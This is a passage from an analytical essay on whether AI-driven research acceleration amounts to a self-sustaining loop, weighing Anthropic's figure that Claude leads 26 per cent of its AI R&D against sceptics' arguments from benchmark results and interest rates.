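The loop sustains itself only when *f* reaches 1. Below that, even if AI accounts for nine tenths of all progress, the extra progress will still die away if people stop contributing. The model leaves out, among other things, that progress also needs chips and experiments, which AI may not be able to speed up, and that *f* itself may change as AI improves. But it shows why even good evidence that AI speeds up research is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

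Five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Many people outside Anthropic will take "leads" to mean that Claude was in charge. Anthropic uses the word for work that people still supervise, at a level of autonomy it calls AL4. It also disclosed that it used its own models to rate the work.

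If that 26 per cent of the work produced 26 per cent of the progress, *f* would be 0.26, and research would be going about 35 per cent faster than people could manage alone. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, if Claude leads mainly the easier tasks or if supervising it takes up much of the time it saves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report on a model released the same month, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A doubling would require an *f* of 0.5 in the simple model, so the two findings are compatible, and neither is evidence that the loop sustained itself in September 2026.

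The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is more striking than the level itself, and it supports a forecast that feedback will grow stronger. Predicting a self-sustaining loop requires the bridging premise that the rise will continue through the hardest parts of research, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. One company's ratings of its own models over six months can't establish that premise.

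Amodei did not commit a motte-and-bailey by the six tests for a fair charge. He said in June that AI writes most of the code and in September that recursive self-improvement is starting, but nobody has shown him retreating from the second claim to the first when challenged and then returning to it. His recommendations don't clearly depend on the strong claim either. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. These could be worthwhile even if a self-sustaining loop were only a serious possibility, because they would take time to set up.

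His wording was careless, though. In June, Anthropic had publicly explained what recursive self-improvement was and said that it had not happened. When its chief executive said three months later that recursive self-improvement was starting, he should have said whether he meant the same thing by the term.

### From "no explosion yet" to "nothing unusual"

Sceptics also have a weak claim, that there has been no intelligence explosion so far, and a strong one, that nothing unusual is happening and so nobody needs to prepare. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about Anthropic's forecast. In September, the writer Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* made the sceptical case in more detail. He read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, as we would expect if AI were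 getting better at exams without getting much better at research.

That is good evidence against a loop already under way. It also counts against the forecast that feedback is growing quickly, so it partly conflicts with Anthropic's figures, which measure something different at a different company. A fixed set of research tasks allows a fairer comparison between models, while a company's daily work is closer to what matters but harder for outsiders to check.

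"No explosion yet" doesn't by itself imply "nothing unusual". In the simple model, an *f* of 0.26 makes research only about a third faster, which an observer might not notice among all the other things that affect progress. The observer would see much the same whether *f* was going to stay at 0.26 or reach 1 within a few years, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about the future unless there is also evidence that *f* isn't rising. Some changes have plainly been unusual, such as the rise in the like-for-like ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

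Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, shows that a sceptic can make the weak claim without the strong one. He argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth. Growth of 10 per cent a year would put them near 10 per cent, and they are far below that. He also cited research which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points in response to major model releases, which suggests investors were disappointed.

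These figures reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Halperin still considered AI important. He forecast five years like the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard", though he said this would not yet be the singularity.

A motte-and-bailey charge against Naam would fail the first test unless a critic could quote him saying that nothing unusual is going on. As with Amodei, nobody seems to have made the charge. It would be fair against a sceptic who told a parliament that AI progress was ordinary, responded to a question about Anthropic's figures by saying there had been no explosion, and then opposed outside evaluators on the ground that progress was ordinary.
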